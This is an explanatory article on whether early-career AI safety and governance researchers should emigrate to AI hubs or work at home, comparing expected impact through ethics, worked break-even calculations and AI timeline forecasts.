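# Working on AI safety at home or in the US, UK, EU or China: how early-career researchers can compare the impact

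## The choice and who faces it

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to test whether they do. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how companies build AI and how people use it. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in the US and China, and a few governments have the most power over them. People who want to enter either field therefore often have to decide where to work as well as what to work on.

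On 6 January 2026 a reader from Latin America put that decision to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, in a post titled *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* (lamparita, 2026). The reader wanted to help prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI through policy, but had noticed that many of the influential positions require US citizenship. "Would we need to migrate to the US to make a big impact?" lamparita wrote, and asked for stories from non-US citizens who already work on AI policy. The answer depends on the reader's country, profession and age, which lamparita did not give.

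### What the work is and where people do it

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places most technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, researchers experiment on existing models. They build tests for dangerous abilities such as deception, study what goes on inside a model to explain its behaviour (interpretability), or design ways to stop a system from causing harm even if it is unsafe (control). Theorists work more with mathematics. They define a property that a safe system should have, then look for algorithms that have it or for ways to check whether a system does. The employers are AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits. They are mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with some openings in university cities such as Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston, and remote work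 is increasingly possible.

AI governance covers a wider range of jobs. In 2023 80,000 Hours expected six kinds of work to be important:

- government work, which includes drafting, passing and enforcing rules
- research on policy and strategy, especially research that turns a general worry into a proposal a government could adopt
- industry work, for instance on the policy team of a frontier developer
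- advocacy and lobbying
- third-party auditing and evaluation, in which an outside organisation tests a company's models, as the nonprofit Alignment Research Center did for OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2023
- international work and coordination

Location matters more for some kinds of AI safety work than for others. Governments usually hire their own citizens, but a researcher can live almost anywhere and study how to verify compliance with an international agreement.

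The four major jurisdictions are the US, the UK, the EU and China. The US has the largest share of the leading companies, China has its own, and the UK has DeepMind, which is also subject to the US government's authority because Google owns it. The EU matters mostly as a regulator, because companies that sell in its market have to follow its rules. Other organisations advise governments. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* recommends, among others, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which analyses AI and national security, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the UK government. Cities with many such organisations are called hubs, and the usual examples are San Francisco, Washington, London and Brussels.

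The field is still small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts a few dozen people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

Most of the published debate about where to do this work comes from effective altruism, which *Effective altruism in depth* describes as both a field of research into the best ways to do good and a practical movement that acts on the findings. One of its principles is impartiality, which means giving no extra weight to people merely because they are similar to oneself or live nearby.

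That origin affects the advice available. The career reviews that 80,000 Hours listed in August 2026 include one on AI policy in the US government and one on AI safety and governance related to China, but no AI review for any other country. A reader in Nairobi or Jakarta will find much less written for them, but that is at best weak evidence that they can do nothing useful there.

### Four terms

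Expected impact is the sum of the good a plan would do in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. Harms count as negative. *Expected value*, by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people, which has an expected value of 0.10 × 100 = 10 lives. An effort with a 20% chance of saving 50 people also comes to 10, so the two are about equally worthwhile in advance, although each will most likely save nobody. Careers don't come with such exact numbers, and 80,000 Hours seldom calculates them for its own advice, relying instead on rougher signs such as how neglected a problem is. It also says that impact is not the only thing to weigh and names loyalty to friends and family as another, which is an important consideration for someone thinking of emigrating.

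Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a role and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The patient revives with permanent spinal damage but would have recovered fully in the paramedics' care, so the bystander made the outcome worse despite saving a life. Similarly, if a think tank has two equally good finalists for a job, the one who gets it adds little that the other would not have added.

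80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines career capital as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that help a person have more impact later. Reputation also counts. A graduate who spends two years as a junior analyst at a Washington think tank may change no policy in that time but leave with publications and contacts in Congress.

Personal fit is roughly a person's chance of excelling in a particular job. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* defines it more strictly as the person's productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other candidates likely to take it. Someone who would write three useful briefings in the time the others would average two has a fit of 1.5. Because fit depends on the other candidates, the same person's fit can vary from place to place. A lawyer who knows some machine learning may be an ordinary applicant in Brussels but the best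 applicant for a job at a ministry in Asunción.

### Go to where people build and regulate AI

One position is that people should work where the frontier developers and their regulators are, or failing that in a hub. The main argument for this, made in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, is that Washington is likely to matter more for AI than any other regulator, because its jurisdiction covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as important links in the chip supply chain. Supporters of this position also argue that even fairly junior staff can make a large difference, because politicians lack the time to master every subject and rely on people they trust. They add that good ideas are often less scarce than people inside government who can turn them into rules that work.

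80,000 Hours wrote that page for people considering US government jobs, not to advise foreigners to move. It says that most federal roles require citizenship and points non-citizens to think tanks instead. It also warns of long hours, partisan hiring and a higher risk of doing accidental harm than on most other governance paths. The government's power increases the harm from bad policies as well as the benefit from good ones, and bad policies are hard to reverse.

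In the hub version of the argument, a person who cannot work for a government can still work near one. In August 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed an opening for a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, in London (£84,000 to £103,500) or Washington ($134,500 to $170,000). The job was to do independent research for policymakers and companies. The centre hires in those two cities to be close to the people it wants to inform, although nothing in the job description requires a particular city.

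*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, written by an anonymous European in 2020, concluded that the average career would have more impact in the US. US national security policy looked more impactful than European foreign policy or British science policy because the US has more global influence, more advanced AI, and more jobs in government and think tanks. It also looked more impactful than EU regulation, though the case was weaker. The post adds that Europeans who move to the US need an employer to sponsor them and can get the best government jobs only after naturalisation, which takes about six to ten years.

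According to the post, the verdict might flip if hundreds of people from the effective altruism community were one day trying to influence US policy and very few were doing so in Europe. The field has grown enormously since then, but the 80,000 Hours figure of over a thousand people is a worldwide total, so it doesn't show whether that has happened. The post also predates the EU's AI Act, so anything it said about the content of European regulation was a guess. It is still useful, but more for the structure of its reasoning than for its ranking.

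### Use the advantages one has at home

The other position starts from what a person already has: citizenship, a native language, a network, and a political system they understand. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* takes this position and recommends two kinds of work, while acknowledging that working from outside the main centres is harder and that "Brazil can't regulate the U.S. AI industry."

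People can do technical governance research, which tries to answer the technical questions that any scheme for governing AI would raise, almost anywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, offered a fellowship for it in 2026 that did not require relocation. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that fellows could do remotely or from Washington or London. It paid $18,000 and had a September 2026 deadline. Such programmes let people test their fit before they spend years and savings on a move.

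The post's other, more contested recommendation is to work on national policy. It suggests that a country could be the first to endorse a treaty banning the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), sign a preliminary agreement to that effect with other countries, or ban frontier development on its territory while permitting everyday uses of AI. It also argues that advocates may meet less opposition elsewhere than in the US, where they face lobbyists with tens of millions of dollars.

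The evidence offered for this is thin. Part of it is a wargame in which teams played the US, China and the EU. The developers mostly ignored the EU team's policies until that team announced a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, which both other teams signed. This was a single game, wargames are not reality (a caveat included in the post), and the team that announced the treaty was playing the EU rather than a small state. The real-world examples are summits. Japan used its turn as host of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, to set up the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, while France, host of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, moved the agenda away from safety, partly under American influence. These cases support the claim that a host country can set the tone, but they don't show that the tone changes what frontier developers do. The suggested policies are also based on the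 view that a ban on superintelligence is desirable, so someone who doubts that will value them differently.

Both sides agree that the US government has far more influence over frontier developers than Brazil's does. They disagree about how likely a newcomer is to get a job where they can use that influence, and about how much a government without it can still achieve. The chance of getting such a job varies from person to person, so an argument that is sound for one reader can be poor advice for another.

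### Three starting points

*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* says the choice between paths should depend on three things: the impact of the average career in each, personal fit, and the person's starting point, meaning the career capital they have compared with what the path demands. Citizenship is a large part of that starting point.

For a citizen of a major jurisdiction, home is one of the places where AI is built or regulated. An American in Washington gets the same advice from both positions. An American in Austin may not, but has a decent local option. 80,000 Hours describes state governments as faster and less competitive than the federal one, and counts Texas among the states most worth working in. Chinese citizens have access that outsiders can rarely get. The anonymous European thought very few Europeans could make a policy career in China, so a Chinese expert who leaves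 may be hard to replace. EU citizens are in a more mixed position. Brussels is open to them, but most of the leading companies are elsewhere, and the European post would generally advise against a foreign policy career in another member state, such as a Dane working in German foreign policy.

A middle power is a country with economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the US nor China. Britain, France and Germany fit that description, but for their citizens, home is already a major jurisdiction. The choice is harder for people from countries such as Japan, Brazil, India or Canada. Their governments can fund research and take part in the summits or host them, but they mostly lack authority over the companies. Some people from these countries work both at home and in a major jurisdiction over a career. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* is by a Brazilian who spent time at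 the Oxford Internet Institute, then set out to map what the region was doing about extreme risks from AI and how it might contribute in a way that served its own needs. *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC* (low- and middle-income countries) is by another Brazilian, who worked at home for a year on Condor Camp, a project that looks for talented Brazilian university students to work on such risks.

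Citizens of a country with little voice in AI policy face the widest gap between the two positions. Their government regulates no frontier developer and has no seat in the G7 or the G20, the wider group of major economies, so the power-based argument for leaving is strongest for them. They also often have the weakest passports and the least money to absorb a failed attempt. At home they can do research that does not depend on place, train others, or press their government to act jointly with its neighbours. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* points out that places without AI labs would lose almost nothing by banning frontier development. But a ban prevents nothing directly where nobody was going to train a frontier model, so its value depends on whether other countries follow.

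lamparita could belong to either of the last two groups, since Latin America includes both Brazil and Honduras. A second passport can also move a person from one group to another: an Argentine who holds Italian citizenship may take a job in Brussels on the same terms as someone from Milan.

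## Cause neutrality and impartiality between countries

Both positions on where to work assume that the newcomer should work on AI. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible still has to decide whether to work on AI, and that decision affects where to live. A Kenyan with little chance of a job in AI policy may have a very good chance of one in public health. People often confuse two principles that bear on this choice. Cause neutrality is about which problem to work on, while impartiality between countries is about whose interests count.

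### What cause neutrality means

Cause neutrality means choosing which problem to work on by expected impact, without prior attachment to any one problem. *Cause neutrality*, a reference entry, gives the example of someone who values everyone's welfare equally. They should not fund dementia research if it is not the most effective way to help people, even if a relative had the disease. The result depends on the person's values, so someone who gives great weight to animal suffering may rank factory farming above both dementia and AI and be just as neutral.

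People also use the term for three other things:

- being unsure which problem matters most (cause agnosticism)
- having resources that could serve any problem, such as money (cause generality)
- spreading effort over several problems at once, as a large foundation might (cause divergence)

Cause neutrality implies none of them. A person can compare every problem fairly, conclude that AI is by far the most important, and work on nothing else for forty years. But uncertainty affects career choice. Someone unsure whether to work on AI or pandemics has reason to look for skills that are useful for several causes, and to try AI work for a year to learn whether it deserves more of their time.

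Personal preferences make it hard to compare problems fairly. Someone who has always wanted to live in San Francisco will more readily accept the case for working on AI, and someone who dreads leaving their parents will be quicker to notice its flaws. People should recheck their reasoning when the plan they judge most effective is the one they already wanted.

### Whose interests count

Impartiality between countries means counting people's interests equally wherever they live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives Bernard Gert's general definition. A person is impartial in some respect, toward some group, if and only if their actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group benefit or suffer harm. Here the respect is the choice of a career and the group is everyone in the world. A person can therefore be impartial between countries when choosing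 a job and still put their own children first at home.

A Kenyan who cares only about Kenyans can be neutral about causes by comparing work on malaria, corruption and AI strictly by how much good each would do for Kenya. Someone can also be impartial between countries without being neutral about causes, for example if they care equally about everyone but give to the hospital down the road out of habit.

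Neither principle implies that anyone should move. In *Outsiders*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2004) wrote that he could think of nobody who had disputed that distance in itself is irrelevant to the duty to help. He added that distance can still affect how sure we are that our help will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* makes a similar point about a drowning swimmer. A bystander on the bank has a duty to help because they are able to, and someone far away who can start a rescue machine by pressing a button has the same duty. Opportunities to influence AI policy are often in Washington, but some people can act on them from as far away as Jakarta.

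The ancient Stoics applied this thinking to careers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), they held that a good person serves human beings as best they can, which sometimes means advising a government abroad. A cosmopolitan therefore has to consider emigrating but doesn't have to emigrate. Socrates seldom travelled, and he may have thought he could serve humanity best from Athens because it had more freedom of speech than other cities.

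Someone who wants to help only their own country may also need to move abroad. *Researching priorities in local contexts*, an EA Forum post, points out that some people could help their country most by earning a high salary in a richer one and donating to effective charities back home. The argument for moving is even stronger with AI, because a catastrophe caused by an American company's model could kill Kenyans too. A Kenyan who cares only about Kenya could therefore have good reason to work in Washington.

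### The argument for leaving, premise by premise

The argument from cause neutrality to emigration has four premises:

1. AI risk is the most important problem for one more person to work on.
2. Most of the influence over it lies abroad.
3. I can reach that influence.
4. I would use it well there.

If all four premises are true, moving probably does more good than staying. They need not be certain, because a modest chance of a very influential job can be worth more than a secure job with little influence. But the doubts compound, so someone fairly confident of each premise may still have little reason to be confident of all four.

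Some people reject the claim about AI's importance because they think a catastrophe is unlikely, and others because they care more about animals or about people who are poor today. Someone who accepts the claim may still be bad at the work. That is a reason to choose another problem, unless AI matters so much more that a mediocre contribution to it does more good than an excellent one elsewhere.

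The claim that most of the influence lies abroad is wholly or partly false for citizens of the major jurisdictions. It also matters less to people who can work from anywhere.

The premise about access is weakest for people who want a government job but lack the right passport.

Someone who gets the job may still do little good in it. For example, a newcomer who misunderstands Congress could promote a bill that backfires. I expect this problem to be most common among people whose main strength is knowing how their own country's politics works.

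How much a hub improves someone's work is hard to measure, and most of the evidence is anecdotal. matthes (2026), in *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, argued that effective altruists (EAs) who can do their jobs from anywhere should reconsider living in expensive cities. matthes had bought a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield for £70,000 and estimated that housing in London cost three to six times as much. The savings can pay for a longer job search or for starting an organisation that might fail. matthes thought that most people overestimate what they gain from a hub after the first one to three months, but made an exception for people early in their careers, who benefit from every contact. This exception covers many of the people deciding whether to emigrate.

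Several commenters disagreed. ElliotTep, who had moved home to Melbourne after six months in Oxford and four years in London, suspected "a large drop in impact" because useful conversations were rarer and few employers would hire someone in such a distant time zone. NunoSempere had moved to Paraguay, saved 80 to 90% of their earnings and used consulting profits to start Sentinel, a forecasting group. But they thought they might have had more impact in the US if living there had helped them raise more money. None of them can know what impact they would have had elsewhere. Sheffield is also about two hours from London by train, so matthes's experience is a poor guide for someone in Lagos.

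### Staying home to work on something else

A person with poor access to AI work abroad may do more good at home on another problem. *Researching priorities in local contexts* describes two hypothetical people from the same country with similar skills, who would both excel in one of effective altruism's main fields. If one of them is well connected in government, that person may do more good by turning down the usual jobs. Similarly, an applicant with little chance of an AI fellowship in London might be the best person available to run a vaccination programme at home. A cause-neutral applicant would then favour the vaccination programme.

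The post distinguishes how people in a place can do the most good for the world, with the skills, money and contacts they have, from how to do the most good for that place. Local effective altruism groups had been mixing up these two questions, and the post recommends asking the first. The two can have very different answers. A preliminary analysis cited in the post found health programmes about ten times as cost-effective in Nigeria as in Colombia. A Colombian who wants to improve global health might therefore do best to stay in Bogotá and work remotely for an organisation that helps people in poorer countries.

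Sometimes the two questions have the same answer, as with malaria in Burkina Faso or AI risk in the US. AI safety can also be a good local choice outside the US. For example, Effective Altruism Singapore concluded from its research that the country's comparative advantages were AI safety and alternative proteins.

People disagree somewhat about whether groups should ever study purely local priorities. One commenter, Sjir, replied that such research can train charity evaluators and show that a group cares about local problems before it asks people to consider problems elsewhere. The post's author came to see more value in it, partly because the charity GiveDirectly said that its cash transfers in the US had led to much larger donations for its work abroad. The author still warned that a group could drift toward local causes and lose most of its impact.

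A comment on *Local priorities research* argues, more practically, that without research on local careers, advice is useful only to the few who would move abroad. Many people stay because of family, language or a lack of career capital. This is a good reason to look for the best local options, though it doesn't show that they are as good as those abroad.

### Do we owe more to our compatriots?

The argument so far gives a compatriot's welfare no more weight than a stranger's. Many people disagree because they believe in special obligations, which are duties owed only to particular people, such as their children, their friends or anyone to whom they have made a promise. If people also have special obligations to their fellow citizens, an emigrant may owe their country something even when they could do more good elsewhere.

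One argument from reciprocity is that a Ghanaian engineer whose government paid for her degree has received a benefit from her fellow citizens and should return it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the impartialist reply that the state provided the benefit, so she may owe the state her cooperation and obedience to its laws, but it does not follow that she owes her fellow citizens extra help. I think this reply is weaker where a government trained someone on the understanding that they would serve at home, because that understanding is close to a promise.

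In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) bases special duties to compatriots on the value of the nation itself. Miller argues that national identity is valuable for its own sake and also helps people pursue shared projects such as democracy and social justice. The special duties are part of what makes a nation an ethical community. Miller doesn't think they override everything else, and weighs them against human rights and fair dealings with foreigners.

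Critics object that nobody chooses where they are born, so it is odd for birth to create extra duties to compatriots. Most people think they owe their parents something despite not having chosen them. But the comparison with family is doubtful because most compatriots are strangers to each other.

Impartialists can accept duties to compatriots without thinking that compatriots matter more. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, describes these duties as general duties that people have divided up. Everyone on a crowded beach has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if they all dived in they would get in each other's way, so the job falls to the lifeguard. States look after their own citizens for much the same reason. When someone has no state to protect them, as with a refugee, all states share the responsibility.

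Goodin's theory is about the duties of states and their officials. A graduate who has not taken a government post does not yet have those duties, so the theory gives them only a weak reason to stay in their home country. Goodin also observes that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than citizens. For example, a government may let factory fumes harm its own people but not people across the border. By analogy, an American who works on AI safety rules at home may be helping the US meet a duty to people in other countries.

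*The Special Obligations Objection*, an introductory article that defends utilitarianism, adds an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two parents who cannot communicate each choose between giving their own child a small benefit and enabling the other parent to give the other child a larger one. Each parent helps their own child more by choosing the small benefit, whatever the other parent does. But if both choose it, both children end up worse off than if each parent had enabled the larger benefit, so partiality can defeat its own aims. A partialist could agree to cooperate in such cases and remain partial in others, so the argument doesn't refute partiality.

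Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that everyone's good matters equally from an impersonal standpoint, but he questions whether that standpoint should dominate our decisions, since each of us has a life to live. On that view, someone may stay in their home country for a marriage or an ageing parent without claiming any duty to the nation.

Moderate partiality toward compatriots changes fewer decisions than one might expect. Suppose an Australian gives other Australians' welfare 1.5 times the weight of anyone else's. A job in Canberra that does 100 units of good, all of it for Australians, counts as 150. A job abroad that does 200 units, spread evenly over the world, still counts as about 200, because Australians are only about 0.3% of the world's people. With these weights, she should take the job abroad, but she should stay if it would do only 120 units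 of good. If both jobs reduce the same global risk, the extra weight doesn't change their ranking, because Australians get the same share of the benefit either way.

### One graduate, three jobs

Suppose this Australian is a law graduate with two job offers in Canberra, one in farm animal welfare and one in biosecurity (protection against pandemics and other biological threats). She could also compete for an AI policy job at a Washington think tank.

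Being neutral about causes means comparing all three without favouring AI because her friends work on it or animals because she grew up with them. How much she thinks animal suffering matters could settle the question. Australia raises many animals for export, so her government has considerable power over how they live, and she could try to influence it without emigrating.

Impartiality between countries makes both the biosecurity job and the AI post look better. If she counted only Australians, she would ignore the people elsewhere who stay healthy because an outbreak ended in Australia. The AI post's benefits would also go mostly to people in other countries.

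She can't tell from principle alone whether the Washington think tank would hire her, or whether she would do better there than the next candidate. She can find out part of this by applying, which takes little effort. If the think tank turns her down, I think she should take the biosecurity job, unless she gives animals a lot of weight. If it makes her an offer, she has to decide how much more urgent AI is than pandemics. A special obligation to Australians would matter only if the two jobs then seemed about equally good.

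## How to compare the expected impact of two places

The Australian graduate's choice depended on two guesses: how likely the think tank was to hire her, and how much more she would do there than the next candidate. A simple formula can combine guesses like these, whether the plan is to stay or move. The guesses may still be bad, but working through the formula shows which ones the answer depends on.

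### The formula

For each plan, take every future year t, multiply four quantities together, and add up the results:

expected impact = Σ p(t) × r(t) × d(t) × w(t)

- p(t) is the probability of holding a relevant role that year.
- r(t) is the influence of the role.
- d(t) is how much better the person does the job than whoever the employer would otherwise have hired.
- w(t) is how much that year matters for the outcome, compared with other years.

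If the runner-up would have done equally well, d is zero. Someone who gets one and a half times as much done as the runner-up would has a d of 0.5.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers for a single year, that a lawyer has a 30% chance of getting a Washington job with an influence of 10, and would do it slightly better than the next candidate (d = 0.2). At home she has a 60% chance of getting a ministry job with an influence of 2, but nobody else there knows any machine learning (d = 1). Her expected impact is twice as high at the ministry (0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2) as in Washington (0.3 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.6), even though the Washington job is five times as influential.

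Researchers can compare two places using only a ratio, such as a guess that a role abroad would be four times as influential as the one at home. They don't need to measure influence in absolute units, which nobody can do.

### Five years of medicine for US residency

A Taiwanese student with a background in computer science asked an online forum about going to medical school and then applying to work in the US as a resident doctor, because emigrating as a software engineer had become difficult. This would mean about five extra years on work irrelevant to AI. The student guessed that living in the US might multiply their impact by 3 or even 10, but wasn't sure that this was enough to justify the extra years.

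Suppose the student has T years left in which their work can still affect how AI turns out, and that all of those years matter equally. Suppose also that the chance of holding a relevant role is 0.5 at home and 0.3 in the US after the detour. Every number here is illustrative except the five years and the guess of 3 to 10.

Count a year in a relevant role at home as 1 unit. Staying is then worth 0.5 × T. A year in a role in the US is worth M units, where M is the multiplier, but the student gets only T − 5 of them, so moving is worth 0.3 × M × (T − 5). The two plans are equal when

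M = 0.5T / (0.3(T − 5))

| Useful years left (T) | Value of staying | Years left after the detour | Multiplier needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15 | about 2.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | about 4.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 or fewer | 2.5 or less | 0 | no multiplier is enough |

The student can also guess how much residency would multiply their impact and use the same equation to find how many useful years they would need. If residency triples their impact, the detour is worth it only if they have more than about 11 useful years left. If it multiplies their impact by ten, they need more than 6.

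The chance of success matters just as much. If it were 0.1 in the US instead of 0.3, the multiplier would have to exceed 5 even for someone with unlimited useful years. The length of the detour is also uncertain, because it depends on immigration rules as well as the degree. If the detour took eight years and the chance were still 0.3, someone with 20 useful years would need a multiplier of about 2.8. Someone with 8 would have no reason to start, because no useful years would be left afterwards.

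It is easy to count the difficulty of finding a job twice. M should leave it out, because M compares a year in a role abroad with a year in a role at home. If the student's 3 to 10 already allowed for that difficulty in each country, the chances of 0.5 and 0.3 should drop out of the calculation, and the break-even multiplier falls to T / (T − 5), which is about 1.3 at T = 20 and 2.7 at T = 8.

People who replied to the student were sceptical. One advised firmly against the medical degree, because it would be hard to stay motivated through years of training for a profession one plans to leave. This person also doubted the multiplier, since AI safety nonprofits would probably hire a similarly good candidate who already had a US work permit. They suggested building rarer skills elsewhere and moving later, once employers had more reason to want the student in particular. The years before the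 move could then do some good too.

### How many useful years are left

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability, and the comparison often depends on them when the route to a job abroad is slow. A five-year detour takes up a quarter of a career if timelines leave 20 years to work, but five-eighths if they leave 8. Someone who could start a job abroad within six months would lose little under either forecast.

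The shortest prominent AI timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, roughly, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without any AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

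Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had multiplied the rate of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of that. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and had no firm explanation for why their earlier model was wrong. But several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on one model.

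Other current forecasts give much longer timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had a median of 2047.

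The two forecasts are about different milestones, and an automated researcher could arrive well before the panel's AGI. That explains only part of the gap of more than twenty years. The survey is also older than METR's estimate, and recent progress is evidence against its slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, but anyone relying on the longer dates will probably have to revise them.

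For the Taiwanese student, the break-even multiplier depends heavily on how long human work stays useful. If they began the detour in January 2027, they would finish around the end of 2031. If their useful years run until 2050, the multiplier is about 2.1. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027 and human work matters for another five years after that, T is about 6 and the multiplier has to be 10.

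Nobody knows how long human work will keep mattering after such a milestone. Governments and companies may make some of the most important decisions afterwards. A deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues want, would add years in which human work is useful.

### Planning with a range of dates

People often treat the median of a forecast as a deadline, which can give badly wrong answers. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance of having 4 useful years and a 40% chance of having 20 (illustrative numbers again). Their median is 4, which makes the medical route look hopeless. Averaged over both cases, staying is worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20) = 5.2. Moving is worth nothing in the short case and 0.3 × M × 15 in the long one, or 1.8M on average. The break-even multiplier is therefore about 2.9, close to the bottom of the student's range. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that most people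 should not commit to either short or long timelines.

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, made a similar calculation using a public forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website. The forecast gave a 9% chance that AGI already existed and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, then six years away. If all work after AGI were worthless, a six-year delay would preserve 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a little over twice as effective. The forecast is out of date, but the method still works. Lawsen added that a PhD is a poor example of pure delay because students do research along the way. Medical training is a much better example, at least for someone who wants to work on AI.

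One commenter replied that the sum treats every year before AGI as equally valuable. In a fast-growing field, early work helps train and recruit later workers, so a year of work now might be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one a decade later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people couldn't finish it in one year even if ten people could in ten. Lawsen answered that people working just before AGI will have a clearer picture of what it will look like, and that senior researchers may become more useful as more juniors need direction.

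The term w(t) in the formula accounts for this disagreement. If each of the next three years counts three times as much as any later year, the student's break-even multiplier rises from 2.2 to 2.9 at T = 20, and from 4.4 to 7.8 at T = 8.

Many people go further and argue that researchers should plan for short timelines even if they are unlikely, since in that case fewer people would be working on the problem and the danger would be greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, accepts both points but argues that which timelines to plan for depends on the type of work. For direct work on preventing AI from taking power, one person can probably achieve the most if AI research is fully automated within a few years. Work on how well the future goes if AI doesn't take power, such as preventing coups that use AI, probably achieves the most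 if full automation is more than ten years away.

In the same note, Forethought expects that if automation comes by the end of 2027, it will happen in the US, at one of today's leading companies. By 2045, it thinks China and the US are about equally likely to be in front. The multiplier for living in the US may therefore be highest if automation comes too soon for someone to take a slow route there. If automation comes later, a slow route becomes feasible, but it is less certain that the US is the right destination.

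### Most impact may come late

A dual US and UK citizen, living in Britain and open to moving, asked on a forum whether policy work in the US would have much more impact. They had missed the deadline to register for the US military draft, which ruled out many federal jobs. One person replied that, for most people, the difference in impact between similar American and British roles was unlikely to outweigh personal fit and the chance of getting the role. The respondent added that most impact comes relatively late in a career, so people who give up early lose much of their potential impact. The respondent was only moderately confident, did not work in government, and made an exception for people who are young, single and find moving easy, a description that fit the person asking.

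An American academic who spent six years in US government before moving to Britain mostly agreed. They saw good reasons to prefer the US, because it is large and other governments at least consider what it does, but thought fit and opportunity probably mattered more.

Experience may increase a person's impact many times over, though the estimates are rough. *The career and the community* (2019) suggests that someone with experience in another field may be over ten times as valuable as they were as a new graduate. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that a person who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

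Suppose a researcher's impact grows by the same percentage each year, reaching ten times its starting level after ten years. The second decade of a 20-year career then contributes about 91% of the total. Now suppose two people have the same chance of getting a job. One works in the field at home for all 20 years. The other moves abroad immediately and has three times as much impact each year, but is unhappy and leaves the field after ten. The person who stayed at home achieves more than three times as much in total, and would still be slightly ahead if the career abroad had been ten times as influential.

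If a person has only ten useful years and a move would end after five, staying still has more impact than a move with a threefold advantage, but far less than one with a tenfold advantage. Over four years, seniority hardly matters, because the last year is worth only about twice the first. The late-impact view is therefore strong if a person expects 15 or 20 useful years and weak if they expect fewer than about five. On short timelines, present fit still matters, but persistence has little time to increase impact.

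Someone who would last equally long in either place benefits from the better location every year, including the most productive ones, so the argument doesn't favour home as such, even on long timelines. It does count heavily against the medical route. If impact grows at this rate once the student starts AI work, the detour removes their five most senior years and raises the break-even multiplier at T = 20 from 2.2 to 5.4.

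Slow preparation can still be worth the risk when it builds relevant skills. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* compares a sprint, which achieves 5 units on short timelines and 2 on medium ones, with a long investment, which achieves 0 and 50. The investment has the higher expected impact unless short timelines are more than about 91% likely. That threshold depends heavily on the assumed 50 units, and would drop to about 62% if the investment achieved only 10 on medium timelines.

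In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd suggested that people aim for the years when two effects balance. Their ability to help rises with experience, while the value of each extra person falls as the field grows. For most young people, that means planning for somewhat longer timelines than the shortest plausible ones. Established people gain less from waiting and can concentrate on short timelines.

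### What the formula leaves out

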